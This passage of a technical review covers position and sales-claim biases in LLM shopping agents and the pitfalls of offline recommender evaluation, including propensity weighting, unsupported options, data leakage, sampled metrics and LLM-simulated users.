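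A high price-equivalent can also mean that price has little effect on a model's choices. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the product with the best-seller claim even when it cost more than twice as much as the other, but it was also nearly as likely to choose the more expensive of two identical products as the cheaper one. Across four wordings of the same request, GPT-4o's price-equivalent for the best-seller claim ranged from 10.2% to 17.7%, so the method is better for ranking labels than for giving exact values.

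In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) also converted the effect of expert claims into an equivalent discount, but they tested price and claims in separate experiments. Buecheler and colleagues had agents weigh the two against each other in a single choice, which is closer to what an agent faces in a shop.

In these tests, GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of the trials where the added sentence had little influence. In an earlier experiment by Cherep and colleagues, GPT-4o favoured the second product when ratings and prices were equal. One difference is that the earlier agents moved between browser tabs, while these agents saw both products in one message.

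The same method can measure the effect of position in terms of price. When two identical products cost the same, every model almost always chose the first. For GPT-4o, pricing the first product 1% higher was enough to cancel that advantage. In ACES, by contrast, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The difference probably comes from the comparison as well as the models. A 1% discount is decisive between otherwise identical products, but it is easily outweighed among eight products with different brands, ratings and features.

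### Why task-completion scores miss these effects

Developers commonly test whether shopping agents can complete a task, such as finding a particular item and putting it in the basket. ACES included tests of this kind, in which only one product had the requested brand, colour or price. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed them. Claude Sonnet 4 failed only when asked for a colour, in 3.8% of trials. All three were also nearly perfect at finding a product that was 10% cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones.

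Position has the least influence under these conditions, because one option is clearly right. Real requests are often less specific. If someone asks for a good mousepad, an agent that buys one from the top row gets full marks for completing the task, and so does an agent that buys a better one from the bottom row.

Randomising the order of products can show whether an agent prefers a product or a position, provided that testers compare how often it chooses each position. Suppose that an agent always chooses the first of two products, A and B. If A is always first, A appears to be the favourite. If each product is first in half the trials, each gets 50% of the choices, and the agent appears indifferent unless testers also break down the results by position. In the price audit, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option in about 97% of trials, and Buecheler and colleagues left it out of their comparisons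 between models.

### Tests of newer models

The original ACES experiments excluded reasoning, the intermediate steps that many newer models work through before answering, so their results may overstate the effects on agents that reason. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced their inspections less than it reduced people's. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected their final choices mainly at lower reasoning effort.

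More reasoning does not reliably remove position effects. In the 2025 experiments with equal ratings and prices, OpenAI's reasoning models GPT-5 and o3 showed no significant order effect, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the second product by 47 percentage points. Besbes and colleagues report that position effects still differed between models in a later round of ACES, which covered Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview.

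Among the more recent systems in the 2026 price audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave little weight to position, with first place offsetting a price premium of only 1.2%. It also tended to avoid products labelled "Only a few left in stock", choosing them in 19% of trials at equal price, compared with 95% for GPT-4o. The audit also covered Jev, a September 2026 model from TypeSafe AI that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. Jev chose the first option in 60.1% of trials. When the sales claim that influenced it most appeared on the first product, Jev still favoured that product at a 26% premium, but when the claim appeared on the second product, a premium of about 4% cancelled its effect.

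There is less evidence on the leading models of late 2026. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, surveyed their product recommendations in 161 categories. In 28 categories, all the models shared one dominant first choice. Anthropic's Fable and Opus tended to recommend Anthropic's coding tool, and OpenAI's Sol and Astra tended to recommend OpenAI's. The survey did not test position, so it cannot show whether these models still favour particular places on a page.

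### From simulated shops to real purchases

ACES, the two-product experiments and the price audit all used artificial choices. The ACES agents saw a single page, did not read reviews or go back to compare products, and knew nothing about the buyer's past purchases. Researchers also wrote the requests. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that most of this research relies on researchers' own queries and direct connections to the models, whereas consumers use apps and websites. The products were ordinary consumer goods, so the effects may differ in size for medicines, courses or job vacancies.

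Estimates of harm to buyers need further assumptions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a platform and six sellers that learned by trial and error how to profit from an agent's biases. Consumer surplus, measured as the chosen product's quality minus its price, fell by 37.1% when both the platform and the sellers adapted, and by 27.0% when only the platform did. It rose by 9.6% when only the sellers adapted, because the better sellers could afford to improve their descriptions most and the platform still ranked by quality.

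The simulated agent was a formula, not a language model. Affonso set its position effects partly from the 2025 ACES results, and position alone accounted for most of the harm. If Wadi and Ma are right that more reasoning weakens these effects, the harm could be much smaller for agents configured to reason more.

An agent's bias towards a product doesn't necessarily mean the buyer is worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) draws this distinction and cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. Many more people selected randomly chosen eBooks when an AI system actively promoted them in conversation than when they appeared in ordinary search placement. But when participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, their choices didn't differ significantly between the groups. This is a narrow test of satisfaction, but the experiments on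 shopping agents had no buyers whose satisfaction could be measured.

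## Why logged data cannot score options that were never shown

The experiments on page design and shopping agents compared options that were already on the page. A replacement for a recommender system would also show people options that the old system did not, and the old system's log contains no reactions to them. Statistical corrections can make up for options that the old system showed rarely, but not for those it never showed, and this gap may not be visible in the final score.

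### What a missing click can mean

A missing click is evidence against a vacancy only if the job seeker noticed the vacancy and disliked it. They may instead have overlooked it or never been shown it. The examination model can correct for overlooked vacancies, but only among those the system displayed.

An analyst could ignore the gaps if the data were missing at random, meaning that the chance of a gap depends only on what is in the log and not on the missing value itself. Recommender logs rarely meet this condition, because systems show people items they are likely to choose, and people decide which items to open or rate.

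Marlin, Zemel and colleagues tested the condition on Yahoo!'s online radio service in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012). They asked 5,400 listeners to rate ten songs chosen at random, then compared these ratings with those the same people gave during normal listening. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer for the random songs. About 65% of listeners also said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

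In 2022, the Chinese video app Kuaishou inserted randomly chosen videos into some users' feeds for about two weeks. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,472 users and 5,486 videos that appeared in both the normal and the random records. On average, people watched 34% of a video's length in the normal feed and 13% when the video was inserted at random. The normal feed sent videos to people who were likely to watch them, so its averages are a poor guide to how other people would respond. Differences in timing or position may also have contributed to the gap.

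Such gaps can reverse a comparison between two systems. In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues started from a complete table of film ratings and revealed about 5% of it, with low ratings less likely to appear. They compared two sets of predictions that contained the same number of mistakes. The first set predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the second predicted five stars for some four-star films. Across the complete table, the average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Calculated from the revealed ratings alone, it was 0.011 for the first and 0.173 for the second, which made the worse predictions look better. This happened because few one-star ratings had been revealed, so the calculation left out most of the serious mistakes.

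### Inverse propensity scoring

Schnabel and colleagues compare recommending an item to giving a patient a drug. In both cases, a researcher sees the outcome of the choice that was made and wants to know what would have happened with a different one. Inverse propensity scoring estimates this by giving more weight to the outcomes of recommendations that the old system rarely made and the new one would make often.

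Let $x$ be what a system knows about the person and the situation, $a$ the option it shows, and $r$ the outcome, such as 1 for a click and 0 for none. The old system shows option $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, which is the propensity, and the new system would show it with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$. If $q(x,a)$ is the average outcome of showing $a$ in situation $x$, the value of the new system is

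$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, q(x,a)\right].$$

The log contains outcomes in the old system's proportions. Multiplying each outcome by the new probability divided by the old one cancels those proportions:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\, q(x,a)\right] = V(\pi).$$

With $n$ displays in the log, the estimate is therefore

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

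Suppose a system chose at random between two options, showing A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. In 1,000 displays, it showed A 900 times and got 90 clicks, and showed B 100 times and got 20 clicks. Its overall click rate was 110/1,000, or 0.11. To estimate the click rate of a new system that always shows B, we give each display of B a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each display of A a weight of zero. The estimate is (20 × 10)/1,000 = 0.20, so the new system should get nearly twice as many clicks.

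In this simple case, an engineer could get the same answer by dividing B's clicks by its displays. The weights are useful when the old system showed B more often to some groups than to others, because they make each group count in proportion to its share of all users.

The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many logs, but any one estimate can be far off. If B had been shown with probability 0.01, each click on it would have a weight of 100 and would move the estimate by 0.10. If B's true click rate were 0.20, about 14% of such logs would contain no clicks on B, and the estimate from those logs would be zero.

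More data can reduce this problem. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the old system rarely showed what the analyst wanted to evaluate, and the weighted log was only as informative as an unweighted log with 5.3% as many rows. Collecting five times as many displays per user roughly halved the error.

When two systems often show the same options, reweighting logged data can identify the better system more reliably than a live test. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) compared two similar algorithms in 10,000 trials. A standard A/B comparison chose the worse algorithm in 27.49% of trials, and propensity weighting did so in 9.05%. Each weighted estimate was less precise on its own, but both came from the same log, so they tended to be too high or too low together, and these shared errors largely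 cancelled when the estimates were compared.

### Clipping, self-normalisation and doubly robust estimation

One way to make the estimates steadier is clipping, which caps the weights. If B's propensity is 0.01 and the cap is 20, a click on B moves the estimate by 0.02 instead of 0.10. But the average estimate for a system that always shows B falls from 0.20 to 0.04. That is below A's click rate of 0.10, so the engineer would probably keep showing A, even though B's click rate is twice as high.

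This bias affects the options that the new system favours much more than the old one did, which are usually the reason for building it. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, looked for a workable ceiling using data from Criteo, an advertising company. To detect improvements of about 1%, they needed a ceiling below 100 to keep random error small enough, but one above $10^{23}$ to guarantee low bias.

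Self-normalisation divides the weighted outcomes by the sum of the weights instead of the number of displays. Suppose B has a propensity of 0.01 but happens to appear 14 times in 1,000 displays instead of the expected 10, and gets three clicks. The extra appearances raise the ordinary estimate to 300/1,000, or 0.30. The self-normalised estimate is 300/1,400, or 0.21. Self-normalisation usually reduces random error but adds a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows. Jeunen and Gupta (2026) proved in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that subtracting a well-chosen constant from the outcomes gives an error no higher than self-normalisation's in large samples.

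Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction and uses the log to correct it. In the notation of Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, slightly simplified, the estimate is

$$\hat{V}_{DR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{r}(x_i,\pi) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\bigl(r_i - \hat{r}(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right],$$

where $\hat{r}(x_i,a_i)$ is the predicted outcome of the option shown, and $\hat{r}(x_i,\pi)$ is the average prediction for the options the new system would show. In the original example, suppose that a model predicts a click rate of 0.15 for B. The 100 displays of B should then have produced 15 clicks but produced 20. The correction is 10 × 5/1,000 = 0.05, which brings the estimate to 0.20.

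The estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are accurate. This helps when engineers have to estimate the propensities, but they must also build and check a second model. Gilotte and colleagues also found that the method hardly reduces random error when clicks are rare. If about one display in a thousand leads to a click, even a good prediction differs greatly from most outcomes, which are either 0 or 1.

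### Options with a propensity of zero

If the old system never showed option B, the log has no outcomes from B to reweight. B's click rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and the log would look the same. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that propensity weighting then leaves out exactly the outcomes that the never-shown options would have produced. Neither clipping the weights nor collecting a larger log from the same system can correct this.

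The methods still produce a number if the new system also uses some options that are in the log. Suppose that it would show B half the time and a new option, C, the other half. B's click rate is 0.20, as before, and the old system never showed C. The true value is somewhere between 0.10 and 0.60, depending on C. Each method fills the gap with a different assumption:

| Method | Estimate | Click rate assumed for C |
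|---|---|---|
| Propensity weighting | 0.10 | 0 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.20 | 0.20, the same as B's |
| Doubly robust, with a model that predicts 0.05 for C | 0.125 | 0.05 |

Assuming an outcome of zero for options that were never shown is cautious if outcomes run from 0 for no click to 1 for a click. But if a hospital scores harm from −1 for the worst outcome to 0 for none, the same assumption counts an untried treatment as perfectly safe. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example on this scale, in which a bad system has a true value of −0.7 and makes 60% of its choices from options that were never shown. If each of those choices leads to the worst outcome, propensity weighting leaves out their contribution of −0.6 and estimates the system's value at −0.1, so it looks as good as a good system whose true value is −0.1.

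Sachdeva and colleagues examine three ways to handle unsupported options. Engineers can stop the new system from choosing them, but it may then never offer the best option. They can predict the missing outcomes from similar options, which works only if the predictions are accurate enough. Or they can consider only systems that rarely choose unsupported options, an approach that worked particularly well in the researchers' experiments. This third approach limits the possible error but doesn't show whether the unsupported options were any good.

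A newer way to fill the gap uses a language model to predict, from a person's history, which of two lists they would prefer. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes one such method, which assumes that people will like items similar in meaning to those they liked before. The method is meant to reduce the number of systems that need a live test, not to replace live tests.

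### Whether random exploration solves the problem

Engineers can avoid zero propensities by sometimes showing options at random and recording the probability of each choice. Netflix's results are strong evidence that this can work. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used logs with recorded probabilities to estimate how much engagement Netflix would lose if it removed particular rows of titles from its home page. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the losses measured in 11 A/B tests that removed rows.

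Exploration can be fairly unobtrusive. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* describes a 2014 example in which a search engine always kept its top candidate and included each other candidate with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The test ran for a week on a small fraction of users and still recorded about 15 million page views. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes exploring only the options that existing logs do not support, so that fewer people receive experimental recommendations.

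Random exploration provides evidence only about the options it includes. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Kuaishou inserted random videos into its recommendations 1,186,059 times. These videos came from a pool of 7,583, while the normal recommendations in the same dataset covered about 32 million videos. The experiment therefore did not reduce uncertainty about most of the catalogue.

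Kuaishou also made the insertions without telling users. A randomly chosen medicine could cause serious injury, whereas a dull video only wastes a few seconds. Dudík and colleagues note that ethical concerns often lead researchers who study treatment rules to use existing records instead of experimenting on patients. Those records have the original problem, because doctors do not choose treatments with known probabilities and may respond to unrecorded signs of illness.

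Medicine allows random assignment in clinical trials. The usual justification is that experts are uncertain which treatment is better, patients have agreed to take part, and an independent committee can stop the trial if one group does badly. A prescribing system could explore on the same terms by choosing at random between two treatments that a doctor considers equally suitable for the patient, but it could not justifiably choose at random from all available drugs.

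In hiring, the harm from showing random options depends on who loses a place. Adding one real vacancy, chosen at random, to a job seeker's list does little harm because the person can ignore it. Adding a random applicant to a recruiter's shortlist takes some interview time. Removing an applicant to make room, as Kuaishou did with videos, could deprive that person of a job. Random selection is easier to defend among applicants whose assessments are too close to separate, since none has a clearly stronger claim.

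These limits leave some options untested, and whether that matters depends on why the system excluded them. A doctor doesn't need a randomized experiment to know that a patient should avoid a drug that previously caused a severe allergic reaction. But if a job site has never shown engineering vacancies to people without degrees, the reason may be only past habit, and the site can't tell from its log whether the rule is wrong. Said and colleagues suggest asking users or experts to judge the missing items directly, though they expect this to be difficult on a large scale.

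### Exclusion before the final ranking

An option that retrieval never selects has a propensity of zero, even if the final ranker explores at random, because the ranker can shuffle only the candidates it receives. Testers can miss these lost options if they test the ranker alone. Suppose ten vacancies suit a job seeker and retrieval finds two of them. If the ranker puts both in its top ten, its recall@10 is 2/2 = 1 when testers count only the retrieved vacancies, but 2/10 = 0.2 when they count every suitable vacancy in the catalogue.

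Testing retrieval separately is not enough either. *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) proves that choosing a retrieval model by its own score, without considering what the ranker could do with its candidates, can produce the worst possible system overall. This is a worst-case result and does not show how often such failures happen. Chapagain recommends reporting how much each estimate depends on combinations of retrieval model and item that the old system rarely used.

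Engineers can sometimes find the faulty stage without showing users anything new. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes how Pinterest investigated why fresh content seldom appeared in its search results. For a small sample of queries, engineers retrieved far more fresh items than usual and scored them with a relevance model. Some of these items were relevant, so the problem was in retrieval. In Pinterest's related-image recommendations, most of the loss of fresh content occurred at the ranking stage. This check works only if the relevance model is accurate for items that few people have seen.

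### FunnelAudit

Engineers often switch off components one at a time to find which one is responsible for a result. In *FunnelAudit* (September 2026), Li, Luo and colleagues tested how much this misses. They rebuilt a recommender with nine retrieval methods, a step that merged their results and a final ranker, using data from film ratings, beauty product reviews and online retail purchases. They examined 258,809 incidents, each pairing a person with an item the person later chose, to find out why the item did or did not reach the top ten.

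In one incident, the film *Mary Poppins* came 15th. Seven of the nine methods had retrieved it. Li and colleagues switched off one of the two that had not, and the film stayed outside the top ten. It also stayed outside when they switched off three other methods instead. When they switched off all four, it rose to sixth. The first method had never retrieved *Mary Poppins*, but it had supported competing films that took up places in the candidate list.

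Li and colleagues call a component responsible if switching it off changes the result, either alone or after other changes that don't affect the result themselves. Across three datasets and three ways of merging the retrieved lists, switching off one component at a time identified only 0.36% to 7.45% of the responsible components, counted across all incidents.

The low figures partly reflect this broad definition. A component counts as responsible even if it matters only after three others are switched off, which may never happen in practice. Li and colleagues therefore also grade responsibility, from 1 for a component that changes the result on its own towards 0 for one that does so only after many other changes. The average grade was between 0.15 and 0.27. Even if switching off a single component has no effect, an engineer cannot conclude that it played no part.

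Between 90% and 98% of the items left out of the top ten stayed out under every permitted combination of changes. The retrieval stage may still be at fault, because the audit could switch retrieval methods off but could not add a better one. On the beauty data, the nine methods together retrieved only 27.7% of the items that people went on to review. Yet limiting the ranker to the retrieved candidates, instead of letting it rank the whole catalogue, changed its top-ten scores by less than 2%. The ranker would seldom have placed the missing items in the top ten anyway, so its scores barely reflected their absence.

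The audit used reconstructed systems, so its percentages may not apply to commercial ones. It also required testing every combination of components, and each additional component doubles the number of combinations. It covered only items that the user later rated highly, reviewed or bought. A job site has no such record for a suitable vacancy that the job seeker never saw.

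## How offline tests can rank systems wrongly

In many offline comparisons, researchers pick the system with the higher recall or nDCG on held-out choices from the log, without propensity weighting. They must decide how to divide the log, which alternatives each system has to rank, which users to keep and how carefully to tune the older systems. Each decision can change which system scores higher.

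### Future data in the training set

Leave-one-out testing hides each person's last recorded choice and trains on the rest. Unlike a random split, this keeps a person's own later choices out of the training data. Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) found in *Time to Split* that 77.3% of 75 recent papers on predicting people's next choice used some form of it.

Leave-one-out still leaks information through other people's ratings. Suppose Ana stopped rating films in 2015. Ben rated many of the same films as Ana and, later, many of the same ones as Carl, who joined in 2018. A system trained on all three histories can infer that Ana and Carl have similar tastes. It may then recommend a 2019 film to Ana when the test is to predict what she chose in 2015.

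*A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested four widely used models on four datasets. All four recommended items that first appeared after the date of the choice they had to predict. Training on more future data sometimes raised and sometimes lowered a model's accuracy, so the models' ranking changed unpredictably. Even a plain list of the most popular items can draw on future data, because a popularity count over all the training data may favour items that only became popular later (*Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint*, 2022).

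Training only on data from before a single cutoff date for everyone prevents this. To measure how much the split matters, Gusak and colleagues trained more than 200 versions of three models and compared the orders that different splits produced. They used Kendall's tau, which, if there are no ties, is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

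Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In the reference test, systems predicted each choice after a cutoff date from everything the person had done before that choice. Leave-one-out had an average tau of 0.71 with this reference, so the two tests ranked about one pair of systems in seven in opposite orders. Much of the disagreement seems to have involved weaker versions, because the order was similar when the researchers compared only the best version of each model.

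A test that uses a cutoff date can still rank systems wrongly. When the researchers treated all of a person's later choices as a single set to predict, tau fell to 0.43. On one film dataset, this test ranked the reference test's top model last.

### Scoring against a sample of alternatives

Ranking a whole catalogue for every test case takes computing time, so many researchers rank the relevant item against a small random sample of other items. Krichene and Rendle show in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* how this can reverse which of two systems scores higher. The table adapts their example to two systems, five test cases and a catalogue of 10,000 items. Each test case has one relevant item, which is ranked against 99 others when sampling is used.

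| Test case | System A: place in catalogue | System A: average place in sample | System B: place in catalogue | System B: average place in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 2.0 | 212 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 2.0 | 743 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 2.0 | 1,548 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.0 | 5,342 | 53.9 |

In the full catalogue, B puts one relevant item in its top ten and A puts none, so recall@10 is 0.2 for B and 0 for A. In the sample, A's relevant items almost always reach the top ten, so its recall@10 is 1, while B's averages 0.57. The sampled test therefore ranks A above B, even though users would see none of the relevant items in A's full-catalogue ranking.

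Offline tests that rank only a sample of items can order systems wrongly because each sampled item represents about 101 others. An item ranked $r$ in the full list has an average rank of $1 + (r-1)/101$ in the sample, so items ranked second and hundredth end up less than one place apart on average.

Krichene and Rendle suggest using each item's place in the sample to estimate its place in the full list before calculating the score. On real film data, this identified the better system more often than the uncorrected scores did. It would still fail in the example above. An item with no sampled item above it gets an estimated place of 1, and an item with one above it gets 102, so only the first counts towards recall@10. A's relevant items have no sampled item above them in about 37% of draws, so its corrected recall@10 averages 0.37, against 0.22 for B. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation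 Evaluation* (2022) warns that even the best estimator may not recover accurate scores for the top of the list.

Such reversals also occur with real systems. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, compared two models on a dataset of shopping sessions. One model's recall@20 was 8.1% higher than the other's when the test ranked the full catalogue, but 4.7% lower when it used 100 sampled items. They also found that sampling is often unnecessary. On a larger shopping dataset, one graphics processor ranked all 172,756 items 887,369 times in under four minutes.

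### Filtered users, weak baselines and software defaults

Researchers often remove people and items with only a few recorded interactions, because there is little to learn from them. Mancino and colleagues found that these two filters made up more than half of the data preparation steps they recorded. About 39% of the 517 papers in their survey did not explicitly describe their data preparation. Researchers also seldom state whether they applied the filters once or repeatedly, which affects the result because removing rare items can push more people below the threshold.

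Filtering out less active users can favour a system that works badly for new or occasional users. Suppose half the people on a job site have made fewer than five applications. One system has a recall of 0.30 for the active half and 0.05 for the rest, and another has 0.25 and 0.15. Across all users, the second has the higher average recall, at 0.20 compared with 0.175. If the tester drops the less active half, the first has the higher recall, at 0.30 compared with 0.25.

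The amount of training history can also change which system ranks higher. With all the available training data, a neural network in Hidasi and Czapp's tests had 5.7% higher recall@5 than a simpler method that looks for similar past sessions. When they trained both on only the last 14 days of data, the neural network's recall@5 was 29.6% lower.

A new model can also look good because its competitors are weak. Gusak and colleagues cite work by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, who found that only a small fraction of new algorithms consistently beat older ones that had been carefully tuned. Some comparisons leave out a simple method that would have done better. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026), a graph-based rule of thumb had a higher recall@10 than the learned models on five of six datasets, even when the data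 were split by date.

Software defaults can produce the same kind of unfairness. If a researcher tries a hundred settings for a new model but runs the old one with its defaults, the comparison partly measures the extra tuning. Defaults also influence how researchers design the test. Most of the eight popular packages that Gusak and colleagues examined had no built-in way to combine a cutoff date with predicting a person's next choice.

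Even the order of rows in a file can affect test results. In one MovieLens dataset, 27% of ratings share a timestamp with another rating by the same person, and the file lists each person's films by ID number. Software that keeps this order for ties makes different people appear to have watched films in the same sequence. Hidasi and Czapp found that removing the part of a model that learns sequences cut its recall@20 by 25% on this dataset. They attribute that part's apparent value to the file order rather than to people's habits.

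### Agreement with fuller records of preference

Fixing these flaws makes offline tests more consistent with one another, but it does not show that they identify the systems people would prefer. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) checks this more directly by comparing model rankings from ordinary, sparse logs with rankings from dense data, in which people had responded to many more of the options. Convergent validity is the extent to which two ways of measuring the same thing agree.

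The first dataset has a sparse part, with about 32 million MovieLens ratings, and a dense part, in which 51 MovieLens users stated how interested they were in watching films that several algorithms had recommended. The second, KuaiRec, comes from the video app Kuaishou. Its sparse part covers 16.3% of the possible pairings of 7,176 users and 10,728 videos. Its dense part covers 99.6% of the pairings of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, because Kuaishou deliberately showed those users nearly all of the videos.

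The researchers trained 45 models on the sparse data. Varying the training threshold produced 97 versions of these models for MovieLens and 123 for KuaiRec. They scored every version by nDCG under 27 sparse designs, which combined three sets of candidates, three list lengths and three definitions of relevance. The three candidate sets were all the unseen items, 1,000 chosen at random, and 1,000 chosen at random with popular items more likely to appear. The table gives the highest and lowest tau between the sparse designs and several dense measures.

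| Dense measure | Highest tau | Lowest tau |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, at least "interested", top 10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| MovieLens, "very interested", top 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| MovieLens, "very interested", top 100 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| KuaiRec, watched at least 85%, top 10 | −0.17 | −0.46 |
| KuaiRec, watched at least twice through, top 10 | −0.19 | −0.55 |
| KuaiRec, watched at least twice through, top 100 | −0.21 | −0.59 |

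A tau of 0.29 means that the sparse and dense tests agreed on which system was better in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On KuaiRec, every sparse design agreed with the dense test less often than chance. At a tau of −0.59, the tests agreed on about 20% of pairs.

The model that ranked first in the dense MovieLens test for the top ten ranked 40th in the sparse test that agreed most closely with the dense one, and no higher than 22nd or 23rd in any sparse test. The second-ranked model did about as badly. But the models ranked third to fifth in the dense test took the first three places in that same sparse test, so the log could still be used to find some good models.

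The usual corrections did not consistently help. Sampling popular items more often raised tau from 0.21 to 0.28 in one comparison ("very interested", top ten), but the same kind of sampling lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18 in another (top 100). Changing the list length in the sparse test made little difference. On KuaiRec, in one design, counting only videos watched at least twice through as relevant improved tau from −0.47 to −0.24, but no design made it positive.

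The KuaiRec results probably overstate how badly offline tests usually do, because the data did not allow a split by date and some models treated viewing time as a rating. Parajuli and colleagues did not test how much either factor contributed. The dense MovieLens data also have weaknesses, since they come from only 51 active users, who had not necessarily watched the films they judged. Even so, the weak agreement on MovieLens is a reason not to choose between systems on an offline score alone, and the KuaiRec results show that a test can be wrong in a consistent direction.

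### Offline scores and live results at OTTO

An offline score can still predict live behaviour in a narrower comparison, such as between settings of a single model. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested this on the website of the online retailer OTTO. They trained one model to predict both clicks and orders, with an adjustable balance between the two. For two weeks in 2024, they randomly divided users into five groups, each with a different balance. The groups saw about 26.5 million recommendations in total.

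A 1% higher recall@20 in the offline test was associated with a 0.9% higher click-through rate (95% confidence interval 0.87% to 0.93%) but a 0.2% lower conversion rate, the share of clicks that led to an order. The conversion estimate is less certain, with an interval of 0.04% to 0.37%. The shop still sold more because the extra clicks outweighed the lower conversion rate.

Wilm and Normann also defined order density, an offline score that measures the share of clicked items in the model's top 20 that the person went on to order. A 1% increase in order density was associated with a 1.3% higher conversion rate, though the interval ran from 0.3% to 2.2%. Recall multiplied by order density predicted the number of units sold.

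These are strong results for one shop and one model. All five groups used the same model with different weights, so the experiment does not show that recall can be used to choose between two differently built systems, which is what most research papers use it for. Clicks and conversions moved in opposite directions, which also matters elsewhere. A job site that chose its system by recall could get more clicks while a smaller share of them led to suitable jobs.

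### Offline tests as a first filter

Few researchers argue that offline tests are conclusive. Hidasi and Czapp call them an imperfect approximation, but note that live tests can take weeks or months and give some users worse recommendations. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* describes the usual practice as a funnel, in which offline estimates rule out most candidates before a live experiment.

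The evidence supports relying on offline tests when an operator is adjusting a familiar system and has checked on the same site that the offline score predicts the live outcome. OTTO meets both conditions. Netflix had similar support for its estimates of what would happen if it removed rows from its home page, because it compared them with live tests.

Using offline tests to choose which systems get a live test is riskier when the candidates work in very different ways, because the live test can catch a bad system that passes the offline test, but a good system that fails it never gets a live test. An engineer who used any of the 27 sparse designs to pick the top 20 MovieLens models for a live test would have left out the two best models in the dense top-ten ranking. An operator could reduce this risk by also live-testing a few low-scoring candidates that work differently from the rest.

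### Language models as simulated users

A language model can serve as a further filter before a live test by acting as a simulated user and comparing two lists. In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, the model receives a person's past items, each marked as liked or not, and two lists of ten recommendations. Items appear only as text, such as news headlines or song titles with artists' names. The model doesn't receive pictures, page layout, full articles or audio.

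Because the order of the lists can affect a language model's choice, the researchers collect six votes for each comparison and swap the lists for three of them. The majority decides, and a three-three split counts as a tie. They repeat this for many people and pairs of systems, then combine the results into a ranking.

They checked the votes against a formula rather than real users' choices between the lists. The formula scored each list mainly by nDCG on hidden interactions from the log, with smaller weights for variety, novelty and pleasant surprises. The most accurate set-up agreed with the formula in 66% of comparisons, but when given two identical lists, it almost never rated them equal.

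The model also chose the better of two lists less often as the difference between their scores grew, with correlations between −0.50 and −0.69. This casts doubt on its reliability as a judge, because larger differences should be easier to judge, although the paper presents the result as a sign of reliability.

The researchers also ranked six recommender systems. The simulated users' ranking had a rank correlation (tau) between 0.00 and 0.40 with the formula's ranking, depending on how the formula weighted accuracy and variety. For propensity weighting, tau was 0.80 when the formula gave accuracy the most weight and −0.40 when it gave variety the most. The accuracy of the simulated users' ranking therefore varied less, but it was not very high under any weighting. With only six systems, none of these values was statistically distinguishable from zero.

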